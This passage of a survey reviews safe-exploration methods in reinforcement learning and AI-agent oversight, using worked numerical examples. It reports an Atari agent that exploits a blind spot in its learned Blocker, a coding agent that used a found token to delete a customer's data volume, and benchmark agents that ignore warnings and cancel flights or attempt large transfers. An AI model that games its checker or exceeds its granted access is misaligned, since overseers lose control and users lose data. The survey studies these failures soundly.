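In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) proved that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs during training has zero constraint violation. The guarantee requires the designer to supply a policy that is strictly within the limits, along with its cost.

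Before each episode, the algorithm calculates a pessimistic estimate of the cost of the policy it would like to try. If the estimate is over the limit, the algorithm makes a random choice between that policy and the safe one, with the odds set so that the average stays within the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.01 catastrophes per episode, the safe policy causes 0.001, and the estimate for the new policy is 0.05. The safe policy then has to run with a probability $\psi$ such that

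$$(1-\psi) \times 0.05 + \psi \times 0.001 = 0.01$$

which gives $\psi \approx 0.82$. In the other 18% of episodes the agent runs the new policy, which may cause a catastrophe 5% of the time. This still counts as zero violation, because the limit applies to the average over the random choice. "Zero constraint violation" does not mean zero catastrophes.

If the designer knows a safe policy but not its cost, the algorithm first runs that policy repeatedly to measure the cost. With the numbers above and ten million episodes planned, the measurement takes more than a million episodes at 95% confidence, even if the limit covers only one step of each episode.

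If the designer doesn't know a safe policy, the algorithm searches for one and may break the limits while it does. Li and colleagues show that the total violation then stays below a fixed amount, however long training continues. This guarantee is useful for a delivery robot that sometimes exceeds its energy budget, but not for a system in which a single violation could be catastrophic.

### Expanding a known safe region

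SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, applies its safety limit to every trial instead of to an average. Engineers use it to tune a machine when some settings could damage it. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) lists applications that include robot controllers and deep brain stimulation.

The engineer supplies a few settings that are safe, a way to measure how safe a setting is, and a threshold *h* that every trial must clear. She also supplies a number *L*, called a Lipschitz constant, which is the most that safety can change per unit of distance between two settings. From the measurements so far, the algorithm calculates a lower confidence bound $\ell(x)$ on the safety of each setting *x*. It certifies a new setting $x'$ if, for some setting *x* that it has already certified,

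$$\ell(x) - L\,|x - x'| \ge h$$

The algorithm picks out the certified settings that might be the best or might let it certify more settings. It tries the one whose result is most uncertain, updates its bounds and repeats.

Suppose a known setting clears the threshold by 2, and *L* is 4. Safety can't fall by more than 2 within a distance of 2/4 = 0.5, so the agent may move up to 0.5 away. If the lower bound there clears the threshold by 1.6, the agent may move another 0.4.

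Now suppose the assumed 4 is too low, and safety can actually fall by 6 per unit. At a distance of 0.5, safety may drop by 3, which puts a setting the algorithm certified as safe 1 below the threshold. Earlier measurements may all be consistent with *L* = 4 if safety falls gently throughout the tested region and steeply just beyond it. An engineer could set *L* to 40 to be safer, but this would limit the agent's first move to 0.05.

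The agent will also never reach the best setting if every path to it from the known settings passes through unsafe ones.

SafeOpt calculates its lower bounds from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and an uncertainty for every setting. Fiedler and colleagues also found that, to calculate valid bounds, the engineer has to know in advance how complicated the unknown safety function can be. This complexity is defined technically and is very hard to work out from ordinary engineering knowledge. As far as the researchers knew, every existing implementation had used a rule of thumb instead and so had lost its guarantee.

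Their alternative, LoSBO, leaves the statistical model out of the safety check and relies only on *L* and a known maximum measurement error. Suppose *L* is 4, the agent measures safety at 2 above the threshold, and the error is never more than 0.5. The true margin is then at least 1.5, so the agent may move up to 1.5/4 = 0.375. The Gaussian process only helps to choose which certified setting to try next, so a bad model wastes trials but doesn't make them dangerous. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) suggests that engineers could obtain *L* from physics or from detailed simulations. A simulation must correctly predict the steepest drop in safety, including at settings where nobody has tested the machine.

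Machines often have several limits at once, such as a maximum speed and a minimum distance from a wall. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extended SafeOpt to tune robots under several limits by certifying a setting as safe only if it satisfies all of them.

These methods seem hard to apply to a coding agent. One wrong character in a file path can turn a command that clears a temporary folder into one that deletes a customer's data, so no useful *L* exists for commands compared by their text. SafeOpt also needs a safety measure that declines before anything goes wrong, such as the distance between two aircraft, but data loss often happens without such a warning.

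### Exploring a landscape without getting stuck

SafeOpt can jump to any setting it has certified, but a rover has to drive to each location and be able to leave again. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) adds both requirements. Its algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, certifies a location only if the expansion rule allows it, the rover can reach it from the certified region, and the rover can get back through certified locations. The last condition keeps the rover from getting trapped. The algorithm can check this condition only because it is given in advance where each action leads, and has to learn only how safe and how rewarding each location is.

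The researchers tested CoLSafe-MDP in simulation on a map of real Martian terrain, where any slope steeper than 29 degrees counted as unsafe. They measured safety by the tangent of the slope and assumed that it changes by at most 0.08 per unit of map distance. The tangent of a 20-degree slope is 0.19 below the limit, so from ground that steep the method can certify other ground up to 2.4 units away, before allowing for measurement error. The researchers took the 0.08 from their earlier test on artificial maps, apparently without estimating it separately for Mars.

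CoLSafe-MDP explored without a violation, while an older method based on Gaussian processes had one, a difference that could easily be luck. CoLSafe-MDP also finished exploring in 0.79 seconds of computing time instead of 10.73, which would matter on a rover with a slow processor. Murali and colleagues also report 1,979 certified safe locations, against 674 for the older method. But their map has only 1,600 cells, a sixth of them unsafe, so the larger figure can't be a count of different cells on that map.

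### Blocking dangerous actions

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested human intervention with agents learning Atari video games. A person watched the agent and stepped in when necessary, as a driving instructor takes the wheel from a beginner. This approach doesn't require calculating Lipschitz constants.

For the first 4.5 hours, a researcher watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent was about to do something catastrophic, he blocked the action, a safe one took its place, and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions. The Blocker took over from the human and kept watching the agent for the rest of its training. Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers defined one for each game:

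| Game | Catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Dying on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 |

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Oversight reduced deaths in Road Runner fiftyfold, but agents still died about 100 times per million frames.

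The researchers also tried penalizing catastrophes without blocking them. Agents trained this way had far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but never stopped having them. In Pong, this seems to have happened because the agents forgot what they had learned. Once an agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it no longer received the penalty, and further training gradually erased the lesson until the agent went there again. Weick worried about something similar in organizations whose operators see the same uneventful result every day.

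A different weakness appeared in Road Runner, where agents can score more points by dying at the right moment on the first level and replaying part of it than by moving on to the harder second level. An early Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this. But after 16 million frames, the agent discovered that it could wait in the top right corner for the Coyote to kill it, which the Blocker did not classify as dangerous, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mislabeled frames in the training data, and the retrained Blocker cut the average death rate by a factor of 20. An agent that earns reward by getting past a checker is in effect searching for the checker's mistakes, so a low error rate on past cases may not last.

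The hours of human work depend on how often the agent attempts something catastrophic. In Pong, a person needed 0.8 seconds per frame, the agent attempted a catastrophe once every 166 frames, and the Blocker needed about 120 examples:

$$0.8 \times 166 \times 120 \approx 16{,}000 \text{ seconds, or } 4.4 \text{ hours}$$

An agent that had already learned to avoid the bottom of the screen would attempt a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 frames. Collecting 120 examples would then take about 110 days of nonstop watching. Training a checker on an agent's mistakes therefore takes longer when the agent already behaves well. Saunders and colleagues suggested using agents that seek out catastrophes early on, possibly in a simulator.

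The chosen catastrophes were also ones that a person could prevent at the last moment. A checker that sees one action at a time is much less useful if the fatal mistake looks harmless and happens hundreds of steps before the catastrophe.

Researchers still combine human and learned overrides. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a robot system in which a second agent learns when to take over, what correction to make and when to hand control back. A human can step in if the second agent fails. For software agents, guards such as ToolGuard do the same job as the Blocker but rely on written rules instead of a person's examples.

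### Handing over to a cautious policy

A system can check whether a trusted policy could still keep the agent safe after an action, rather than judging the action by itself. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) built the SOOPER algorithm around this idea in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. The trusted policy may come from a simulator or from old recordings, and it can be slow and clumsy as long as it is safe.

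Leaving out the discounting of later costs, SOOPER allows an action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$ only if

$$C_t + Q(s_t, a_t) < d$$

Here $C_t$ is the cost so far in the episode. $Q$ is a pessimistic prediction of the remaining cost if the agent takes the action and the cautious policy then runs the rest of the episode. $Q$ comes from a learned model of the world, with a penalty added wherever the model's predictions are uncertain.

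Suppose the limit is 10 and the agent has already used 4. For a familiar maneuver, the model predicts that the agent will use 3 more, and the uncertainty penalty is 2. The total is 9, so the agent may go ahead. For an unfamiliar maneuver with the same prediction but a penalty of 4, the total is 11, so the cautious policy takes over.

Between episodes, the agent practices inside the learned model. A practice run ends as soon as it would trigger a handover, and the agent receives the cautious policy's expected reward from that point on. It therefore learns to avoid handovers when it can do better on its own. As real data accumulate, the uncertainty penalty shrinks, and the agent can safely try more.

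SOOPER stayed within its limits on all five tasks in one set of simulated tests. The researchers then trained it on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tires and was controlled at 60 decisions a second. In five training runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of the cautious policy it started from, and measurements showed that it stayed within its limit throughout.

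*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents SBSRL, an algorithm that keeps several models of the world, all consistent with the data, and accepts a policy only if it meets the safety limit in every one. Suppose the limit is 5 and five models predict values of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 12. SBSRL rejects the policy because the fifth model might be right, whereas a method that relied on the average, 4, would accept it. SBSRL also requires each policy to visit situations where the models are uncertain enough for new data to improve them, and it stops exploring when no safe policy visits such situations.

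On a similar car, SBSRL started from recordings of real driving. In three training runs, it stayed within its limit on the kinetic energy that the car lost in collisions with the obstacle. With a version that used only the average prediction, the car lost more energy in collisions. Because the limit is on lost energy, a car can touch a tire gently and still be within it.

These are the most convincing results for safe exploration on real machines, but they are few. If 45% of SOOPER's training runs broke the limit, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing five runs in a row that didn't.

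The proofs for both algorithms also don't fully cover the cars. SBSRL's guarantee requires drawing enough random models that at least one is close to the truth. Each of the car's observations consists of 45 numbers. Even if a random model had an independent 50% chance of being close enough on each number, it would take about 100 trillion models to have a 95% chance that one was close on all 45. The researchers say far fewer are enough in practice, and they used a small set of neural networks on the car. SOOPER also estimates its uncertainty from disagreement among neural networks, which may make the same mistakes.

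### What each method needs in advance

Vignola and colleagues write that without prior knowledge, safe exploration is generally "ill-posed," because nobody can certify any policy as safe. Their algorithm needs at least one policy that would be safe in every world the designer considers possible. Most of the other methods need something similar.

Several methods also need resets. Someone has to put the race car back at the start after each episode, and both teams list learning without resets as future work. CoLSafe-MDP avoids resets by making sure the rover can always drive back, but this requires knowing in advance where every action leads.

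The agent at PocketOS had very little of what these methods assume. It could have started with commands that only read data, but nothing measurable got gradually worse before it deleted the volume. Of the methods in the table, only an override could have helped, and only if the checker knew that the access token could delete volumes.

| Method | Known constraint | Safe starting point | Smoothness | Measurable safety signal | Resets |
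|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primal-dual | Limit on average cost | Not needed, but breaks the limit while learning | Not needed for the limit itself | Cost of each episode | Yes |
| ZO-LBPG | Limits on average harmlessness | A policy within every limit | Yes, with known constants | Human judgments of harm | Yes |
| Li and colleagues' algorithm | Limits on average cost | A policy strictly within the limits, or some violations early on | No, but only a finite number of situations | Cost of each step | Yes |
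| SafeOpt | Threshold for every trial | A few safe settings | Known *L*, and a known bound on complexity | Noisy measurement of safety | Yes, a fresh trial for each setting |
| LoSBO | Threshold for every trial | A few safe settings | Known *L* | Measurement with a known maximum error | Yes, a fresh trial for each setting |
| CoLSafe-MDP | Threshold for every location | A few safe locations | Known *L* | Noisy measurement at each location | No, but known effects of every action |
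| Human and Blocker | A person's judgment of what is catastrophic | A safe action to substitute | Not assumed, but new dangers must resemble old ones | A person who can see the danger coming | Yes, in the experiments |
| SOOPER | Limit on average cost | A cautious policy that is safe in every plausible model | Yes, with known constants | Cost of each step | Yes |
| SBSRL | Limit on average cost | At least one policy that is safe in every plausible model | Yes, with a known bound on the model's error | Cost of each step | Yes |

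## What an agent acting once cannot find out safely for itself

If an agent acts once and lacks the knowledge that safe exploration methods require, it can't make up for that missing knowledge by exploring more cleverly. A very small example shows this.

### The "Heaven or Hell" problem

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent with two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot tell which is which from anything it can observe before acting.

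Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 point a day in Heaven and nothing in Hell, and will work for 1,000 days. *Regret* is how much less reward an agent gets over a period than it would have got by making the best possible choices. An agent that chooses Hell has a regret of 1,000.

In a second possible world, the two actions are swapped. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart until it acts, so any rule it follows must pick the first action with the same probability *p* in both. It reaches Heaven with probability *p* in one world and 1 − *p* in the other. In at least one world, its chance of reaching Heaven is at most half, so its expected regret is at least 500.

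No exploration rule can improve on guessing here, because such rules use past results to decide what to try next, and the first result arrives after the only choice that matters. An optimistic agent, which tries whatever might turn out best, has no reason to prefer either action. A pessimistic agent avoids both if it can. If a third action safely gave half a point a day, the pessimistic agent would take it and lose 500 points for certain, the same as a guesser loses on average.

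Plaut and colleagues sort the ways around this problem into three groups. Researchers can assume that the agent can recover from every error, give the agent knowledge in advance, or let it ask for help.

The assumption that every error is recoverable can be hard to spot. Some researchers judge an agent only by how well it does from its current situation. By that standard, an agent stuck in a terrible situation is performing perfectly if it has no better option, even if its own mistake put it there.

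### Choosing whether to act at all

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) studied an agent that sees a new situation in each of *T* rounds and either commits, by following a policy it already has, or abstains. Abstaining earns a reward of 0, while committing can gain at most 1 but lose any amount.

Each situation is a list of *n* numbers, and its distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is. Committing has a positive payoff at the origin, and that payoff changes by at most *L* per unit of distance. SafeOpt also requires a smoothness constant of this kind.

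Their Theorem 4.1 concerns an agent that commits in the first round whatever it sees. Suppose that committing at distance *d* pays 1 − *d*, and that *d* is 2 half the time, 4 a quarter of the time, 8 an eighth of the time, and so on. The average distance is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 2+\tfrac{1}{4}\times 4+\tfrac{1}{8}\times 8+\dots = 1+1+1+\dots = \infty$$

so the expected regret of that one commitment is infinite. Waiting for a fixed number of rounds first doesn't help, and neither does committing only with some fixed probability. The agent has to take into account how unfamiliar the situation is.

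The expected regret is infinite only because losses have no limit. If every distance above 2³⁰ (about a billion) counted as 2³⁰, the expected regret would be only 30. That is still far more than the commitment can gain, which is at most 1 point.

Theorem 4.2 shows that caution has limits too. Suppose an agent acts for *T* rounds and every situation lies at distance *T* from anything familiar. Committing always earns a reward of 1 in a good world and 1 − *LT* in a bad one. Take *L* = 1 and *T* = 1,000. Committing once in the bad world has a regret of 999, and never committing in the good world has a regret of 1,000. The agent can tell the two worlds apart only by committing, so its expected regret, averaged over the two worlds, is at least 499.5 whatever it does. No algorithm can therefore guarantee that the average regret per round shrinks as *T* grows.

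Liaw and Plaut's own algorithm works between these extremes. It draws a trusted region around the origin with a radius of ln *T*, which is about 7 for a thousand rounds and 14 for a million, and the agent always abstains outside it. The algorithm divides the region into small boxes. In each box, the agent keeps committing until

$$\hat{\mu} + \gamma + L\sqrt{n}\,w < 0$$

Here $\hat{\mu}$ is the agent's average reward in the box so far, and $\gamma$ is an allowance for statistical error, which shrinks as results accumulate. The last term is the most that payoffs can differ within a box of width *w*. If $\hat{\mu}$ is −2, $\gamma$ is 0.8 and the last term is 0.1, the sum is −1.1, and the agent abstains in that box from then on.

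Inside the region, the agent learns from its own failures, which are tolerable because smoothness limits how bad they are. With *L* = 1 and a thousand rounds, no commitment in the region can lose more than about 7 points.

If the situations always come from the same distribution, the average regret per round eventually falls toward zero, but perhaps very slowly. The main part of the bound on total regret grows as $T^{(n+1)/(n+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds and $n$ is how many numbers describe each situation. Over a million rounds, that is 10,000 points when $n$ is 1 and about 745,000 when $n$ is 45, as in SBSRL's race car experiments. Constants and logarithmic factors make the bound larger still.

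An agent that abstains does not learn how committing would have turned out. So outside the trusted region, it never finds out whether it was right to hold back, much like the learners in the hot-stove example who quit after bad luck.

The model also assumes that doing nothing is safe, which isn't always true. Near the end of Apollo 11's descent, an abort could have come too late to save the crew. Liaw and Plaut also acknowledge that any single loss in their model becomes tolerable if *T* is large enough, but more time doesn't make a real trap tolerable.

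### What happens to agents that try everything

A designer might instead want an agent that keeps exploring until it knows the best thing to do in any environment. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that, under an assumption about the environment it is actually in, such an agent will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated.

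Cohen and colleagues consider *asymptotically optimal* agents. In any environment that a computer program could describe, such an agent's expected future reward approaches the best it could get from its current position. Under one main assumption, the agent eventually either gets destroyed or loses access to everything that could destroy it. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world would have to lose a great many abilities before it could no longer harm itself.

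The proof starts with any plan that the agent might give up on, such as running a certain command whenever a certain prompt appears. Everything the agent has seen is compatible with a world in which running the command once more would bring maximum reward forever. The agent has to do well in that world too, so it can never give up on the plan for good. It therefore repeats every plan endlessly, in every kind of situation that keeps coming up. If a plan has at least a chance $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving *k* attempts is at most

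$$(1-\varepsilon)^k$$

With $\varepsilon$ = 1%, this is about 5% after 300 attempts.

The main assumption, "No Heaven," is that the real environment offers no way to keep reward near the maximum forever. Otherwise the agent might find it and have no reason to explore further. The theorem also applies only to agents that start out treating every computable world as possible. It doesn't specify when the disaster will happen, so an agent that works for a month may finish unharmed.

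To survive, an agent has to leave some questions open. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never find out.

Cohen and colleagues give an example of an agent that stops exploring. One action always earns half a point. The other earns nothing until some unknown date and 1 point after that, or else never earns anything. The agent starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the second action never earns anything, so trying it at the very start is worthwhile. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, that probability rises to about 99%, and another attempt is no longer worth giving up half a point. The agent may therefore miss many points it could have earned later. Its decision to stop depends on the probabilities it started with,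 so here too somebody had to supply knowledge in advance.

### One life in which every mistake is reversible

*You Only Live Once* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced single-life reinforcement learning, the closest formal version of acting once. An agent has data from earlier experience and then gets one long trial in an environment that differs in some way from the earlier one. Nobody resets the environment or helps the agent, and the trial ends when the agent completes the task.

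Their algorithm, QWALE, rewards the agent for reaching situations that resemble the best ones in its earlier data. An agent that has strayed somewhere unfamiliar therefore has a reason to head back. Chen and colleagues compared it with ordinary fine-tuning, in which the agent simply continues its earlier reinforcement learning, over ten simulated lives per task:

| Task | What was new | Successes with QWALE | Successes with fine-tuning |
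|---|---|---|---|
| Move a mug to a coaster | Mug started somewhere else | 9 | 7 |
| Steer a point to a target | Strong sideways wind | 8 | 1 |
| Run forward on two legs | Hurdles | 10 | 5 |
| Close a microwave and a cabinet | Both were open at once | 8 | 6 |

But a "life" could last 200,000 steps, and Chen and colleagues assumed that the agent could recover from any mistake. They even modified the simulated runner so that it could get up after flipping over. Such an agent can make thousands of errors during its single trial.

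A later method, ROAM, adapts faster because the robot already has several behaviors to choose from. In *Adapt On-the-Go*, Chen, Chada and colleagues (2023) taught a four-legged robot behaviors such as walking and limping. At each step, the robot favors the behavior with the highest predicted reward. These predictions tend to be too high in unfamiliar situations, so the researchers first used training to lower each behavior's predicted reward in situations that belonged to another behavior. In simulation, ROAM finished its tasks more than twice as fast as earlier methods. The real robot pulled heavy luggage and slid forward with roller skates on its front feet, although it hadn't trained with either.

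Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, tested what happens when mistakes can be permanent. In one simulated task, a robot arm moves an object around a table but can't reach the floor, so an object that falls is lost for good. As the goal moved closer to the edge, agents without resets went from losing the object in 10% of test runs to losing it in 95%. Agents that trained with resets never lost it. In a matching task with a shelf below the edge, the object left the table just as often, but the arm could always retrieve it. So the cause was irreversibility rather than the difficulty of working near an edge.

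Methods designed for safety also fell into traps in a simpler task, where a point had to steer past a sink that could hold it forever. One agent that planned with a learned world model eventually found a path past the sink, but it fell in while exploring, and an agent with one life could not have tried again.

To decide whether a state is a trap, the researchers save the simulator's state, search for a way back, and then restore the saved state. This test may count too many states as traps, because the search can fail even when a way back exists. A real agent can't run such a test, because it would have to push the object off the table to find out whether it could retrieve the object.

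*Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) describes a similar constraint on language-model agents. It assumes that an agent makes one live attempt at each task and receives one piece of feedback on the outcome, after which the user may move on. The agent can then update its memory or weights before the next task.

### Asking for help

An agent that can't tell which actions lead to catastrophe might be able to ask someone who can. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) gave an agent a mentor who, when asked, shows what he would do in the current situation. Each step carries some chance of catastrophe. The agent never observes that chance and learns only from the mentor's answers.

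Their first result is that, in general, an agent either asks the mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The mentor's behavior may be too complicated to learn from occasional answers.

The outlook improves if the mentor's behavior belongs to a known class of policies that an agent could learn in a setting without catastrophes. Similar situations must also call for similar actions, in the sense that the mentor's choice in one is almost as safe in the other. A doctor's advice about a 3-millimeter spot on an X-ray, for example, probably holds for a 3.1-millimeter spot. When the agent is about to take an action *a* in situation *s*, it looks through the set $X_a$ of past situations in which the mentor chose *a* after the agent asked for help. It asks again if

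$$\min_{s' \in X_a} \|s-s'\| > \varepsilon$$

that is, if even the nearest of them is too different. Otherwise it goes ahead, apart from a few extra questions at random times that help it learn.

In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extended this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in environments with traps. They measure regret by comparing the agent's reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent that ends up in Hell while its mentor reaches Heaven has high regret even if it then acts as well as it can. As the number of steps grows, both the average regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question fall toward zero.

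Both may fall very slowly. The bound on the number of questions grows roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $n$ is how many numbers describe each situation. Leaving out constants, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 questions when $n = 1$ and about 530,000 when $n = 10$. The researchers say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, which would be hard to find for a coding agent's commands.

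*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an agent that decides when to ask a demonstrator for help without measuring similarity. The agent keeps several models of what the demonstrator might do, and gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. Suppose one model gives a 10% chance that the demonstrator would delete a file and a 90% chance that they would keep it, while another gives 40% and 60%. The agent deletes the file 10% of the time, keeps it 60% of the time, and asks the demonstrator the remaining 30% of the time, a share that grows as the models disagree more.

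If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge the whole time, researchers can put an upper limit on its probability with the agent in charge. This limit doesn't protect against mistakes the demonstrator would also have made.

The main weakness of asking for help is that the person asked may be wrong. If Cursor had asked whether it could use the token it found, PocketOS might well have agreed, because PocketOS thought the token was only for web domains. In Austin, a Waymo car did ask whether it was looking at a school bus with active signals, and the remote assistant gave the wrong answer.

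Letting a mentor act may be safer than asking him to approve actions the agent proposes. Cohen, Catt and Hutter designed an agent called Mentee that leaves all its exploration to a mentor, and proved that it eventually does at least as well as he does. They point out that a person may never do something dangerous simply because it is too complicated to occur to him, but could still fail to recognize the danger if an agent proposed it. If the mentor can reliably recognize dangerous actions, they think it is better to have him block those actions, because this interferes less with the agent.

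Help may also be too slow or too scarce. If 30,000 copies of an agent each ask one question a day and each answer takes two minutes, answering them all takes 125 people working eight hours a day. An agent whose mentor is away can still abstain if waiting does no harm.

### Do current agents stop when they should?

All this theory assumes that an agent will stop or ask once it recognizes a reason to. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested whether language-model agents do this, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software. The agent should go ahead with the first task in each pair. The second task is the same except for one change that makes going ahead wrong, such as a missing detail or two contradictory records. The agent gets a pair right only if it completes the first task and refuses or asks for clarification on the second, so an agent that always acts or always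 refuses scores zero.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed but only 59.1% of those they should have stopped. Opus 4.7 was the only model better at stopping than at acting. Models were about as likely to stop on tasks that only involved providing information as on tasks that involved changing something, so possible lasting effects didn't seem to make them more careful.

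Some of the warnings appeared only after the agent had started work, for example when a tool failed or a search turned up a new risk. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent received the warning in a tool's reply but carried on. A better detector of unfamiliar situations wouldn't have been enough to prevent those failures.

Many failures were harmless. In 17.8% of the runs where the agent should have stopped, it held back from the critical action but didn't clearly tell the user why. In 19.7% it took the action. In another 2.6% it gave a reply that counted as a refusal, even though it had usually already taken the action.

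Stopping a task late can be worse than not starting it. Seven models canceled a customer's flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't contain enough money, which nobody had intended as a safeguard.

An automated pipeline produced the tasks, though human reviewers approved 94–98% of a sample, and another language model judged the agents' replies. Developers have since released stronger models, but these are not necessarily better at abstaining. Newer Claude and Gemini models in the test had improved mainly at abstaining, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models had become better at acting and worse at abstaining.

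### What the four practices supply

Near misses can provide the early safety signal that methods like SafeOpt need, for example through the number of safety barriers still intact when an event ends. Most of the theory does not use this information. Plaut and colleagues note that their model leaves out learning from bad but not catastrophic experiences, such as becoming more careful about food after serious food poisoning. Liaw and Plaut's agent does learn from moderate losses, but only because smoothness guarantees that losses in its trusted region stay moderate.

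A simulator can be reset, so the assumption that every error is recoverable holds there. If an agent enters Hell, the developer can record where it was and restore a saved state. Simulators can also produce a safe policy to start from, such as the cautious one that takes over in SOOPER. But both the record and the policy can be wrong if the simulator is inaccurate. The simulator that American Airlines used would have shown the rudder movements that destroyed Flight 587 as safe.

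Counterfactual analysis helps designers decide what to limit and how strictly. A safe exploration algorithm that received only the outcomes of the Davis-Besse plant's most dangerous year would have recorded no harm, but nuclear analysts using a model of the plant estimated a 0.6% chance of core damage.

Vicarious learning comes closest to solving the Heaven or Hell problem, since somebody else may already have tried one of the actions. But an agent may need several reports before it should act. Suppose an untried action leads either to a gain of 10 or to a loss of 1,000, and declining it brings no gain or loss. Trying it is worthwhile only if the odds of a gain are better than 100 to 1. If the odds start out even, one favorable report from a source that is right 90% of the time raises them to 9 to 1, a second independent report raises them to 81 to 1, and a third to 729 to 1. The agent therefore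 needs three such reports. Three reports from copies of the same model may be little better than one, since the copies may make the same mistakes.

Safe exploration has an advantage over the organizational practices because its designers must state their limits and assumptions as numbers before the agent starts. Near Reagan airport, by contrast, close encounters accumulated for years without reaching a threshold that would have required anyone to act.

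Safe exploration methods also give an agent a rule for how far it may go beyond what anyone has tried. Accident reports and near misses mostly show what to avoid, so an organization that relies on them has to judge whether a new procedure is safe enough to attempt. A safe exploration method can also guarantee a limit on the risk over the whole learning period if its assumptions hold, while research on high-reliability organizations offers only evidence that some of them have done well.

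The two approaches can check each other. Suppose a designer assumes that safety changes by at most 4 per unit of distance, and that each measurement is off by at most 0.1. During ordinary work, an agent measures two settings 0.1 apart and finds that their safety differs by 0.9. Allowing for the errors, the true difference is at least 0.7, so safety changes by at least 7 per unit there. The guarantee no longer holds, but nothing bad has happened, and the designer can stop the agent before it relies on the wrong number. This check works only where the agent has already been. If the assumption fails somewhere untested, as in the accidents Downer describes, an accident may be the first sign that it was wrong.
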